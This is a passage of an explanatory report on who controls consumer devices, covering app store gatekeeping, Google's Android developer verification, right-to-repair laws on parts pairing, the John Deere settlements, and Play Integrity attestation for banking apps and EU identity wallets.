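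Suppose a store uses the same scanner to decide what to approve. Developers submit 100,000 of the programs, 100 of them malicious. The store approves 98,901 harmless programs and one malicious one, and nothing else can run.

| Rule | Malicious programs that can run | Harmless programs that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, with everything else allowed | 10 | 9,990 |
| Store, with everything else blocked | 1 | 900,099 |

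The store lets fewer malicious programs through because most of them never reach it, not because it is better at recognizing malware. Most harmless programs never reach it either. Many of those 900,099 programs might have only a handful of users, so a typical owner may never miss one. The loss hurts people with unusual needs and developers who can't or won't deal with the gatekeeper.

Most systems mix the two rules. Antivirus programs block known malware, make guesses about unfamiliar programs from their code and behavior, and let the rest run. Since 2020 a Mac has by default refused to run a downloaded program unless the developer has an Apple certificate and has sent the program to Apple for notarization, an automated malware scan. The owner can override this in the settings. The scan can miss unwanted software. In August 2020 researchers found that Apple had notarized Shlayer, a well-known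 adware program.

On Windows, a company can use App Control for Business to write its own allowlist of signers and hashes. Home PCs with Windows 11 may have Smart App Control, which uses a Microsoft online service to check whether a program is probably safe. If the check is inconclusive, the program runs only with a valid signature. The iPhone is stricter than any of these because its owner has no setting that overrules Apple.

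### From the developer's certificate to the customer's phone

An iPhone app developer normally pays Apple $99 a year and receives a signing certificate. After the developer signs and uploads an app, Apple's software and human reviewers check it against guidelines that ban malware and also cover pornography, payment methods and apps that do too little to be worth listing. Apple signs the apps it approves, and the phone checks that signature before running the code. An app signed only by its developer runs only on test phones registered with Apple.

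To stop approved apps from running unapproved programs, Apple forbids apps to download code that changes what they do. It kept emulators of old games consoles out of the store until 2024, and in most countries it still requires every web browser to use Apple's engine.

Apple can later withdraw its approval. People can usually keep using an app they already have after Apple removes it from the store, but apps stop working if Apple revokes the certificate they were signed with. In January 2019 Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook was supposed to use only for its employees' apps. Facebook had used it to give outsiders, some of them teenagers, an app that collected data about their phone use. The revocation also stopped Facebook's internal apps, including one with its shuttle bus timetable. Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, confirmed in 2008 that the company could also disable an individual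 app remotely, and said it would be irresponsible not to have that power.

### Evidence on malware

In 2021 Apple defended its single store with reports from the network company Nokia, which had found 15 to 47 times as many malware infections on Android phones as on iPhones. The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the store, since the phones also differ in software, age and how quickly they get security updates.

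Apple's review has also missed large attacks. In 2015 Chinese developers unknowingly used an altered copy of Apple's programming tools, XcodeGhost, which added malicious code to their apps. Apple approved about 2,500 infected apps, and 128 million customers had downloaded them, according to internal emails disclosed in a later lawsuit.

Comparisons among Android phones are more useful because the phones run the same system. In its security report for 2018, Google found harmful apps on 0.08% of phones that used only Google Play and on 0.68% of phones that had also installed apps from elsewhere. People who install apps from elsewhere may also take other risks, which could explain some of the difference.

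*How Did That Get In My Phone?*, a 2021 paper by Platon Kotzias, Juan Caballero and Leyla Bilge, used a security company's data on 12 million Android phones. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of unwanted ones, a category that includes aggressive advertising as well as malware. Other stores accounted for 5.7% of all installations and over 10% of unwanted ones. Installations from other stores were therefore more likely to be unwanted, but most unwanted installations came from Google Play because of its much larger share of the total.

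Google's recent figures are much higher. In August 2025 it claimed to have found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources (those outside the official store) than on Google Play. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) raised this to "over 90 times". Google gave no method for either figure, and "more malware" could mean more malicious apps, more infected phones or a higher share of installations. If it means a share, the danger could still be small. If one in 100,000 installations from Google Play were malicious, a rate 90 times higher would be about one in 1,100. The claim that sideloaded sources have more malware is believable, since the older data show the same and criminals whom Google Play rejects have to go elsewhere, but the size of the claimed difference is hard to use for deciding policy.

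### Removals for governments and sellers

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-book readers. A publisher without the American rights had sold them through Amazon's store. Amazon refunded the price, but one student sued because his notes now referred to pages he no longer had. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, apologized, and the company promised not to delete books from American customers' Kindles without their consent, with a few exceptions. One exception was for deletions ordered by a court or regulator, the kind Anderson had warned about in 2003.

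Governments that want to block an app have usually asked for its removal from the store, which is enough to stop new users from installing it. In October 2019 Apple approved HKmap.live, an app that showed where police and protesters were in Hong Kong. Chinese state media attacked the decision, and Apple withdrew the app within days, saying that people had used it to ambush police officers. The developers said there was no evidence of this. The same map stayed available on a website, which Apple's allowlist did not cover.

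Six years later Apple removed ICEBlock, which let people in the United States report sightings of immigration agents. Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had demanded the removal, and Apple again cited the safety of officers. According to the EFF, Apple acted at least partly because of government threats, and Google followed voluntarily. The government had no general power under American law to approve apps, but it could put pressure on the two companies that did approve them.

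Apple also used its position in its own interest, taking up to 30% of digital sales in apps and barring developers from telling customers about cheaper offers on the web. Amazon avoided the commission by not selling books through its Kindle app for the iPhone.

### Lawsuits and competition law

In August 2020 Epic Games put its own payment system into the iPhone and Android versions of *Fortnite*. Apple and Google removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued both.

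Epic Games lost most of its case against Apple in 2021, but the judge ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple did so but charged a commission of up to 27% on those purchases. In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt and banned the charge, though an appeals court later ruled that a smaller fee might be allowed. Soon after the April ruling, Amazon added a button to its American Kindle app that opens its online bookshop, but American iPhone owners still had only one app store.

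Google had always allowed other stores, but in December 2023 a jury found that it had illegally protected its monopoly, partly through payments to phone makers and game companies. The judge ordered Google to distribute rival stores through Google Play for three years. Google suffered a heavier defeat than Apple although its system was more open. It had made deals to stop competition that its system allowed, while Apple had never allowed such competition.

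In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to allow apps and app stores from other sources. iPhone owners in the EU got their first alternative stores in March 2024. A Japanese law on smartphone competition had the same effect on 18 December 2025, and Brazil followed on 18 June 2026, according to Baksheev in *Apple's new iOS terms in the EU are live*.

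Every iPhone app still has to pass Apple's notarization, even if a rival store distributes it, so Apple can block apps outside its own store. In 2025 Apple withdrew notarization from iTorrent, a file-sharing app in the rival store AltStore PAL, citing rules on government sanctions.

Apple also charged for these apps. Until October 2026, a developer on its European alternative terms could owe €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. A free app with three million such installations could cost its developer €1 million a year. Apple has replaced the fee with 5% of digital sales, so developers of apps with no digital sales now owe nothing. PocketGamer.biz's *Apple’s new EU App Store terms face backlash* reports that 18 organizations of developers and digital businesses object to the new commission and to Apple still being able to require registration, review and a contract for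 apps it doesn't distribute.

Baksheev, who runs a competing store, estimates that alternative stores account for well under 1% of iPhone app distribution. One of them, Setapp Mobile, closed in February 2026, citing Apple's complicated and changing terms. The low share could also mean that most customers are content with the App Store. In a 2025 study that Apple paid for, the consulting firm Analysis Group found that developers who paid lower commissions under the European rules had kept or raised their prices on about nine in ten products. So far, the law has let iPhone owners install a few apps that Apple would not carry, such as file-sharing programs, but there is little sign that it has lowered prices.

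### Android's register of developers

While regulators were forcing Apple to loosen its control of the iPhone, Google decided to restrict app installation on Android. Owners of Android phones had always been able to install apps from websites and independent stores after accepting a warning. Frey (2025) announced in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that from September 2026 they could install only apps from developers whose identity Google had verified. The rule would begin in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and extend to the rest of the world from 2027. It covers "certified" phones, a category that includes nearly all Android phones that come with Google's apps.

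Under Google's plan, a developer shows the company a government identity document, pays $25 and registers the name and signing key of each app. When somebody installs an app, a Google service on the phone looks for it in the register. Frey, a Google vice president, compared the rule to an airport that checks travelers' identity separately from their bags. The register is an allowlist of developers, since a verified developer can add a new app without Google reviewing what it does.

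Google argues that a register would make it harder for criminals to reoffend. Without one, a criminal whose fake banking app is blocked can change it slightly, sign it with a new key and release it the next day. With a register, the criminal would also need a new identity. Brazil's banking federation and two of the governments concerned, Indonesia's and Thailand's, welcomed the plan. But criminals can buy stolen documents or pay somebody to register for them, and Google has not published figures on how well the same requirement has worked on Google Play since 2023.

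#### The objections

Google's plan to make developers register was hardest on F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps. Hauck's *Wenn Google bestimmt, was auf dem Handy installiert werden darf* puts the number of apps in the store at about 4,600. F-Droid checks that each app matches its published source code. According to heise's *F-Droid*, the store's operators consider the developer's real identity irrelevant because users can rely on the code. The operators can't make independent programmers register with Google. They could register the apps themselves, but F-Droid said that this would "seize exclusive distribution rights" from the apps' authors. F-Droid expected the rule to end the project.

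The EFF was more worried about the list of names. It imagined a programmer writing an app to help dissidents avoid surveillance, in a country where distributing such an app is a crime. To reach ordinary Android users, the programmer would have to give Google an identity document and hope that Google never handed it to the government. ICEBlock's removal had just shown that American developers might have the same worry.

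In February 2026 F-Droid, the EFF and others published an open letter asking Google to drop the requirement and accusing it of extending its authority into channels "where it has no legitimate operational role" (quoted in TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google to reverse*). More than 60 organizations had signed the letter by late April, according to Wikipedia's *Keep Android Open*. A petition had over 318,500 signatures by late November (Cybernews' *Users accuse Google of trying to make Android more like iOS*).

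#### The one-day wait

Google (2025) gave some ground in November 2025 by promising an "advanced flow" for experienced users who wanted to install unregistered apps. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, set out the steps:

1. The owner turns on developer mode in the phone's settings.
2. The owner confirms that nobody is coaching them.
3. The owner restarts the phone and unlocks it again, which cuts off any call or remote-control session.
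4. After one day, the owner returns and confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
5. The owner allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Each installation still brings up a warning.

The one-day wait is meant to counter a fraud in which a caller claims that the victim's savings or family are in danger and tells the victim how to install malware. It gives the victim time to hang up and ask somebody. Forsythe cited a survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, at a worldwide cost of $442 billion, but those figures cover scams of every kind, and most don't need an app. The delay fits the problem better than the register does. If it covered all apps, it would protect a coached victim even when the criminal had registered under a stolen name, but it applies only to unregistered apps.

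Keep Android Open's *Your phone is about to stop being yours*, a campaign page against the rule, counts nine steps and argues that Google designed them so that almost nobody would finish. This overstates the burden for a determined user. Google's *Frequently asked questions* says that an owner completes the process once per account and that the permission carries over to a new phone. People can also use the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool, to install apps from a computer without waiting. However, a small developer needs users who are only mildly curious, and few of them will wait a day to install a simple app such as a calculator.

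Keep Android Open has a stronger point about who controls the exception. The process runs through Google Play Services, which Google updates separately from Android. Google could therefore bring the check to phones people had owned for years, and it could tighten or remove the exception in the same way.

Students and hobbyists can get a free account without showing an identity document, but they can share apps with only 50 devices, up from 20 at first. Phones in countries under sanctions are exempt, as are employer-managed phones for apps from the employer's own store. Owners can also switch to an uncertified system such as GrapheneOS, although some banking apps use Google's Play Integrity service to block such phones.

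#### Enforcement

Google began offering the advanced flow in August 2026, and the rule took effect in the four countries on 30 September. The rule was narrower than originally planned. In *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, Keverenge (2026) lists seven participating stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Vivo and Transsion. Google had confirmed in June that it would not yet enforce the rule on apps from other stores.

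The first phase therefore provides little evidence about whether the register reduces malware. Google justified the register by pointing to apps from outside Google Play, especially those downloaded from websites, but the first phase does not cover most of these sources. Developers on Google Play already had to identify themselves.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the worldwide rollout is due to start with the same seven stores in January 2027 and spread to every source of apps over several months. Google says that registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installations. This suggests that most people will notice nothing, but it also means that unregistered apps are only a small part of what Google wants to make safer. Some of the remaining developers object on principle. One asks in Cybernews' *Android developers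 outraged* why he should pay Google a "tax" on an app that earns him nothing.

Russia's digital ministry also fears that the check could eventually keep Russian apps off Android phones, according to TechRadar's *Could Google kick out Russian apps from Android for good*. Google has announced no such ban, but a register of developers would make one easier to enforce.

#### Whether European law allows it

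The Digital Markets Act lets a gatekeeper restrict outside apps for security in two ways. The gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of the hardware or operating system, which can apply to every user. It may also offer measures that help users protect themselves, but only as "settings other than default settings", so users have to turn them on.

Liduma (2026), in *What Triggers the Gate*, proposes a test for whether a measure can count as protecting a system's integrity. If a phone treats the same code differently when a different person signs it, the measure is not responding to the code and fails the test. For example, if two hobbyists publish identical calculators and only one hobbyist has registered, Google's check blocks the unregistered hobbyist's app, so the check fails. Liduma makes an exception for a key that has already signed malware, because that history is evidence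 about whatever the key signs next, while a lack of registration is not.

Her test fits the wording of the law, and it stops a gatekeeper from choosing the more generous permission just by describing a measure as protection for the system. The test is weakest in cases of fraud. If a scammer persuades a phone's owner to give an app control of the phone, a court might well decide that the system's integrity has suffered, even though the owner agreed to every step. Liduma cites a 2024 article by Zach Meyers that leaves this question open. The European Commission's answer to a European Parliament question in June 2026 repeated only the wording on integrity. If Liduma is right, Google can offer the check in Europe but must leave it off until a phone's owner turns it on.

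## Parts pairing and the right to repair

Google's developer check can block one of two identical apps because of who signed it. Parts pairing applies a similar rule to hardware. A phone may reject a working screen from another phone of the same model because the screen's identity number does not match the one recorded for that phone. Several American states and the European Union have restricted this practice since 2024. Device owners have won more from legislators on repair than on any other issue in this dispute.

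### How a device rejects a working part

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) defines parts pairing as "using software to identify component parts through a unique identifier". Suppose a repairer has two phones of the same model. Phone A has a cracked screen. Phone B has water damage, but its screen, with identifier 7725, still works.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stored the number of phone A's original screen, 4410, in the phone.
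2. The repairer moves screen 7725 into phone A.
3. When phone A starts, it reads the number from a small chip in the screen and compares it with the stored one.
4. The numbers differ, so the phone turns off some functions or shows a warning.
5. The repairer runs the manufacturer's configuration software, which contacts a server. If the server approves, the phone stores 7725 in place of 4410 and turns the functions back on.

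Until autumn 2024, an iPhone fitted with a screen from another iPhone lost True Tone, which adjusts the display's colors to the light in the room, and one fitted with a battery from another iPhone stopped showing the battery's remaining capacity. Repairers could sometimes avoid this by copying the original part's serial number to the replacement's chip. A part with its own secret key is harder to imitate, because the phone can send it a random number to sign, as a bank's server does with a TPM.

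In a tractor, the part may be a controller, a small computer that runs the engine or the hydraulics. A new controller needs the right software and calibration whatever the manufacturer's policy, so the dispute is over who gets the tool to install and calibrate it. According to a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, John Deere made the only software that could do every electronic repair on its machines and supplied it only to authorized dealers. Russo (2026), in *Right to repair and subsidiarity*, quotes the president of the Iowa Farmers Union, who says that when a farmer fits a good replacement part, the tractor shuts down or shows error codes until a dealer sends a technician with the pairing software.

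### Whether the manufacturers' reasons require pairing

Manufacturers say pairing discourages theft because, without it, a thief who can't unlock a phone could still sell its screen and camera. A phone does need part numbers to recognize stolen parts, but a blocklist of parts from phones reported stolen would be enough. Ordinary pairing uses an allowlist, which also rejects a screen from a phone that its owner gave away.

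The case for pairing is stronger for fingerprint readers and face scanners. An attacker could replace the fingerprint reader with a device that plays back a recorded fingerprint, so the reader and the processor need a shared secret. This justifies turning off an unknown reader, but not the whole phone. Around 2015, iPhones with replaced home buttons, which contain the fingerprint reader, stopped working after a software update and showed only "Error 53". Apple initially defended this as a security measure, but in February 2016 it released an update that restored the phones and left the fingerprint reader off.

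The owner could then turn the fingerprint reader back on by entering the passcode and confirming the repair. That would stop a thief, but the owner still couldn't tell whether the new reader secretly copied fingerprints. The manufacturer's approval therefore has some value for a fingerprint reader, but much less for a battery, which handles no fingerprints.

A badly made battery can catch fire, but the identity check is a poor test of safety because it accepts a punctured Apple battery and rejects a sound one from another company. A warning would alert the owner, or a later buyer, that the battery's origin is unknown, and the phone can still cut the power if the battery overheats.

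The Deere dealer Horizon Ag & Turf says that altering farm machinery can endanger other operators, future owners and the environment. A controller with the wrong software could be dangerous, but a farmer with the right software and instructions can install it the same way the dealer does.

Emissions rules are different because the owner may be the person who wants to break them. Modern diesel engines cut their power when the exhaust treatment fails, and some owners would gladly remove the treatment. An unlimited owner-controlled reset would make that easy, but a temporary one, with a record of its use, would let a farmer finish the harvest without permanently disabling the system. *New John Deere Tools Give Farmers More Repair Control* (Martin, 2026) reports that Deere has added temporary emissions overrides to its own repair tool for owners, so the company evidently no longer thinks that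 only dealers can be trusted with them.

In May 2021 the FTC reported to Congress on arguments like these in *Nixing the Fix*, which drew mainly on public comments and research that the agency had requested for a 2019 workshop. The FTC criticized the lack of diagnostic software, glue that makes parts hard to replace, and limits on the supply of spare parts. In its announcement, it said there was "scant evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions". For example, it had no data showing whether independent shops were more or less likely than authorized ones to misuse customers' personal information.

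This finding concerns the evidence the agency received, not the actual number of fires or thefts. However, manufacturers have the warranty and repair records, and they had strong reason to produce them if they showed a serious danger. Two months later the FTC adopted a policy statement that named "unjustified software locks" among the restrictions that worried it.

### What the laws require

Oregon passed the first ban on parts pairing in March 2024, by 42 votes to 13 in the state House, according to Consumer Reports' *Oregon State Legislature passes landmark right to repair bill*. The ban applies to consumer electronics first made and sold after 1 January 2025. A manufacturer may not use pairing to stop an owner or an independent repairer from installing a working part, even one the manufacturer has not approved. It also may not use pairing to reduce the device's performance, or to show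 misleading warnings about unidentified parts if the owner can't immediately dismiss those warnings.

The law still lets a phone read the screen's number and show a buyer a truthful notice that the screen is not the original. It also lets a manufacturer use pairing to limit a battery that overheats. It does not require manufacturers to supply tools that override anti-theft settings without the owner's permission. The law is less clear about whether a phone may reject a part from a stolen phone.

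Silicon Florist (2024) reports that Apple's John Perry told Oregon legislators the company agreed with "the vast majority" of the bill. He opposed the section on pairing because it would make manufacturers accept parts of unknown origin.

Other laws treat pairing differently:

| Law | Main products | Rule on pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 2024 | Consumer electronics | Bans the three uses described above |
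| Colorado, 2022–2024 | Wheelchairs, then farm machinery, then most electronics | The 2024 law has a ban much like Oregon's |
| Washington, 2025 | Consumer electronics | Has a ban much like Oregon's |
| California, 2023 | Consumer electronics and appliances | Has no ban, but manufacturers must supply parts, manuals and tools |
| European Union, 2024 | Listed goods, including phones and washing machines | Bans software that impedes repair, unless the manufacturer has a legitimate and objective reason |

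EU countries had to apply the European directive from 31 July 2026. Its exception for legitimate reasons, which include protecting intellectual property, gives manufacturers more grounds to defend restrictions than Oregon's law does, but Oregon's law exempts whole categories of products. A separate EU regulation on phones and tablets, in force since June 2025, allows pairing but requires manufacturers to give professional repairers the software to complete it. The regulation doesn't give this right to owners who do their own repairs.

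In August 2026, Bode (2026) counted eight states with some kind of repair law. In November, the Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026) reported new laws in Connecticut, Kansas and Texas, though Bode had already counted Texas.

A right-to-repair law can face years of litigation after it passes. Massachusetts voted in 2020 to require carmakers to give owners and independent shops direct access to the repair data that cars send wirelessly. Carmakers argued that federal safety law overrides the measure, and raised concerns about cybersecurity. An appeals court heard the case in February 2026 and suggested mediation, which the state's attorney general refused, according to the National Law Review's *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (2026). The court had not ruled when that article appeared, more than five years after the vote.

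### What Apple changed

In 2022 Apple began selling repair parts to the public. Customers had to give the phone's serial number when they ordered and contact Apple after the repair to complete the pairing. On 11 April 2024, two weeks after Oregon's governor signed the ban, Apple announced that used Apple parts would work fully in newer iPhones. Since that autumn, owners have been able to finish a repair with Repair Assistant, a tool in the phone's settings.

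Apple also extended its anti-theft lock to parts. If a screen comes from a phone locked as lost or stolen, the new phone will not calibrate it. This is close to the blocklist that the theft argument supports. For parts from other companies, Apple promised to turn on True Tone and show battery capacity where it could, with a notice that it couldn't verify the part.

Apple said it had worked on the change for two years, so Oregon's law can't have been the only cause. But legislators across the country were considering repair bills throughout that time, and Apple had good reason to expect one to pass.

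### The case against John Deere

Deere had promised farm groups in earlier agreements to make tools and parts available. 404 Media reports that the tools and parts were often missing, overpriced or worse than what dealers had, and that there was little or no way to enforce the agreements. The Trusted Computing Group's principles for its security chip had the same enforcement problem.

Farmers sued Deere in 2022, and the FTC and five states followed in January 2025. They accused the company of using its repair software to monopolize repairs. Deere replied that it could not monopolize a service it did not directly provide, according to CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*. In June 2025 a judge refused to decide the government's case in Deere's favor without a trial (Farm Policy News, *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit*, 2026). Deere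 settled with the farmers in April 2026 and with the government on 8 July, both times without admitting wrongdoing.

The farmers' settlement is worth $99 million. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports more than 200,000 eligible customers, which works out at less than $500 each on average, before legal costs. A court document estimates that farmers will recover between 26% and 53% of what they were overcharged, according to a report by The Drive quoted in Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026). Settlements of this kind typically return 5% to 15%. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, still objects that the amount is too low. The court will hold its final hearing on 19 January 2027.

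The government's settlement with Deere does more to address electronic locks. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) would require Deere to offer owners and independent shops the same repair tools its dealers have, on "fair and reasonable terms", for ten years. With these tools, a farmer can replace a controller, install its software, reset electronic locks and restart a machine after an emissions shutdown. The tools must also work offline by 31 December 2026. Deere must file regular reports, and a judge can hold it in contempt or extend the order if it breaks the terms.

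The order has two gaps. Deere can withhold a new tool from farmers until more than half of its American dealer locations have it. Deere also can't yet share some functions for controllers from one outside engine manufacturer until that manufacturer approves.

Deere agreed to comply with the order while the judge considered it, but the order gains the force of law only when he signs it. In September, The Iola Register's *John Deere expands reach into AI* (2026) still described the settlement as proposed.

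Farmers have been slow to use the tools. Deere launched its improved repair software, PRO Service, on 31 July 2025, and a year later it had about a thousand daily users, according to a Wired article that Tsai quotes. The article suggests that many customers don't know about the software. Others may prefer to have a dealer do the work.

### Why repair won where owner override did not

A farmer whose combine stops during the harvest can work out what the delay cost. Seth Schoen's objection to remote attestation in 2003 was that a bank might one day reject an unfamiliar browser, and nobody could put a figure on that danger at the time.

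The right to repair also had supporters whom neither party wanted to offend. According to *Right-To-Repair Laws Create Manufacturer Compliance Maze* (Kramer, Lechner and White, 2026), the movement began with independent car mechanics more than 20 years ago. Farmers and small repair shops supported it in conservative states. The FTC sued Deere in the last days of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, voted against the suit, partly because it interrupted settlement talks (Ferguson, 2026). As chairman under President Trump, he approved the settlement. Russo, writing in a Catholic newspaper in Iowa, defends repair laws with the Church's teaching that larger institutions should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves.

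The narrow demand probably helped most. Repair laws mainly require manufacturers to give owners what they already give their dealers, which is easy for legislators to understand and for courts to check. Schoen's owner override would have required a different chip and ended a use of attestation that film companies wanted. States could also act on repair without waiting for Congress. Even so, most bills fail. Bode cites a campaign group's count of more than 50 bills introduced in 22 states in 2026. The Iowa bill that farmers supported passed the House but had not passed the Senate by September.

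### What remains locked

These laws help owners restore a device to its original state, but not change what it does. The Deere order covers tools that a machine needs to work "in accordance with factory specifications". A farmer can reinstall Deere's software but gets no right to replace it with other software. Similarly, an Oregonian can put any working screen in a new phone, but if its bootloader is locked, the phone can still run only the manufacturer's operating system.

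Oregon's law also exempts cars, farm equipment, medical devices, games consoles and electric toothbrushes. It specifies that a general-purpose personal computer does not count as a console just because it can run games.

Section 1201 limits the states further. A state can order a manufacturer to provide its own pairing tool, but it can't lift the federal ban on selling tools that break the lock. Owners therefore depend on the manufacturer's software and often on its server. If the company shuts down the server, owners may be unable to complete the pairing even if they have a legal right to do so.

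In September 2026 Bode wrote that no state had yet enforced its right-to-repair law. A repair company, Acme Revival, had just brought the first lawsuits under Colorado's law, against the manufacturers of restaurant payment terminals, meeting cameras and digital film equipment. In Oregon only the attorney general can seek the law's penalty, after a consumer complains. The maximum is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of Apple's size, although a court can also order the company to stop violating the law.

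Manufacturers have meanwhile asked for more exemptions. Cisco and IBM supported a 2026 Colorado bill to exclude "information technology equipment" used in "critical infrastructure" from the state's right-to-repair law, arguing that wider access to repair tools could help attackers. Thubron reports in *Colorado's landmark right-to-repair law faces pushback from tech giants* that opponents said the wording could cover ordinary servers and routers. Opponents also argued that waiting for a manufacturer's permission could keep a broken system offline longer.

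## 2014–2026: remote attestation in everyday services

Some phones let their owners replace the operating system, but a bank can still refuse to deal with the phone afterwards. Remote attestation made little progress on home PCs after Microsoft gave up Palladium, but it reached the public through phones from around 2014, when Google introduced a check called SafetyNet for Android apps. Google announced in 2022 that the Play Integrity API would replace SafetyNet, and it shut SafetyNet down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026).

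### A bank transfer with Play Integrity

Suppose a woman uses her bank's app to send €50 to a friend, and the bank uses Play Integrity. Google's *Make a standard API request* describes what happens:

1. The app computes a hash of the request, including the amount and the recipient.
2. The app gives the hash to Google's software on the phone and asks for an integrity token.
3. Google's software returns a signed and encrypted token, which the app sends to the bank's server with the request.
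4. The bank's server forwards the token to a Google server, which decrypts it and sends back a verdict on the phone and the app.
5. The bank's server decides whether to make the transfer.

The hash ties the verdict to this transfer. If someone changed €50 to €5,000 on the way, the bank's server would compute a different hash from the one in the token. Google also blanks the verdict if anyone tries to decrypt the same token repeatedly.

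On phones with Android 13 or later, the evidence comes from the phone's security hardware, which uses a key supplied by Google to sign a statement about the bootloader and operating system, much as a TPM signs its registers. Google tests and certifies phones that ship with its apps, so a bank doesn't have to compile its own list of approved software, as it would for TPM quotes. This makes attestation affordable for an ordinary bank, but the bank receives only Google's conclusion, not the evidence behind it.

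In May 2025 Google tightened the three labels that a verdict can contain. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the new conditions:

| Label | What the phone needs |
|---|---|
| Basic | Working attestation hardware; the bootloader can be unlocked |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a certified system from the manufacturer |
| Strong | The same, plus security updates from the past year |

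Google expected the change to reduce "strong" results by about 14.5% and "device" results by only about 0.4%. App developers receive the "device" label by default and have to ask for the others. According to Bennett (2025), Microsoft planned to enforce the new "strong" conditions by 30 September 2025 in Intune, which companies use to manage employees' phones.

### A secure phone that fails

GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, works with a locked bootloader, but Google has not certified it. *App compatibility with GrapheneOS*, a guide on the project's forum, confirms that it fails the "device" and "strong" checks. A Pixel with the latest GrapheneOS thus fails the "device" check, which a phone that has gone two years without a security update can pass. No label distinguishes that Pixel from a phone with an unlocked bootloader and spyware in its operating system, so a bank can't use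 Play Integrity alone to accept one and refuse the other.

Most Android apps don't use the check, but some that people need every day do. GrapheneOS users can't pay in shops with Google Wallet. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that other payment apps work in parts of Europe, Latin America and elsewhere, but that North America, with about 35% of the system's users, has few alternatives. In the Netherlands, users say that since mid-October 2026 ASN Bank's app has intermittently blocked payments through Wero, a European payment service, although it still shows their accounts. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) found no announcement from the bank.

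The developers of GrapheneOS argue that such apps enforce "Google's business interests rather than security". In August 2026 they accused the financial app Revolut of blocking their users in the name of security while it still supported Android 9, released in 2018 (Horne, 2026, *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*).

GrapheneOS's developers want banks to read the hardware's signed statement directly. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* explains that the statement includes a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system. A bank could accept certified systems and also allow GrapheneOS's published fingerprints, one for each supported phone model. It could also check the date of the last security update, and it would need Google's servers only for a list of revoked keys.

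Google replies that Play Integrity itself blocks nobody, since each developer decides what to do with the verdict. Google wrote in December 2024 that it relies on hardware because this makes the check "significantly harder and more costly for attackers to bypass". It also expected to collect about 90% fewer signals from each phone. 9to5Google (2024) quotes its claim that apps with Play Integrity see 80% less unauthorized use than other apps. That figure is weak evidence, because companies that install the check probably take other precautions too.

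Google is right that any developer can read the hardware attestation directly. But the developer must then verify certificates, track revocations and update the list of fingerprints, all for a small number of customers. Schoen made a similar point in 2003 with his example of a website that admits only approved browsers. A bank may exclude GrapheneOS users just to avoid the extra work, even if it has no wish to help Google.

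Someone would still control a larger allowlist. The phone maker Volla and its partners have started UnifiedAttestation, an open-source alternative in which member companies certify each other's systems. GrapheneOS rejects this as well, according to Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?*, because phone makers would again be choosing which systems people could use. GrapheneOS's own proposal has a milder version of this problem, since a programmer who builds a personal version of Android would still need every bank to accept it.

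### Identity wallets and proof of age

Unlike bank customers, who can change banks, people can't choose another government to issue their identity documents. The European Union requires its members to offer citizens a digital identity wallet, an app that holds identity documents on a phone, by the end of 2026. Biometric Update's *EU recommends white label age verification app, but member states are wary* reports growing doubt that most members will meet the deadline. The wallet's provider must confirm that the app is genuine before a government issues documents to it.

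EU rules don't specify how the provider should do this. In a letter of 12 August 2026, a European Commission official told a member of the public that the rules neither require nor recommend any company's integrity service (*EU Digital Wallet and Digital Sovereignty feedback*). The Dutch research organization Waag Futurelab says that the Netherlands and Italy nevertheless use Google's Play Integrity unconditionally. Italy's *Wallet Solution Requirements* call for the most secure method that the phone's operating system offers, and give Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest as examples. Waag also claims that the EU recommends Play Integrity and that the service violates the Digital Markets Act (Security.NL's *Europese digitale ID-wallets cadeau voor Apple en Google*). The Commission's letter contradicts the claim that the EU recommends it, and the claim that it violates the Act would need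 a legal ruling.

Germany relies mainly on Android's own hardware attestation and may drop Play Integrity, according to Wildenhain's *EUDI Wallet & Linux Phones*. The German interior ministry (BMI) points out in its *MDVM Concept* that the security of a wallet's PIN depends on the phone's software, and that phones in practice have no certificate of how well they resist attack. The German system therefore monitors phones for known security flaws.

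Switzerland, which is outside the EU, announced in August 2025 that its wallet would work without Play Integrity. The Swiss Confederation's *swiyu wallet* (2025) lists concerns about data protection, dependence on Google and people who don't use Google's services. The wallet instead requires a locked bootloader, a sufficiently recent system, unrevoked attestation keys and the government's signature on the app. It can accept a system with a "trusted fingerprint" chosen by the government, as GrapheneOS suggests. This is good evidence that a government can check for a modified system without requiring Google's version of Android.

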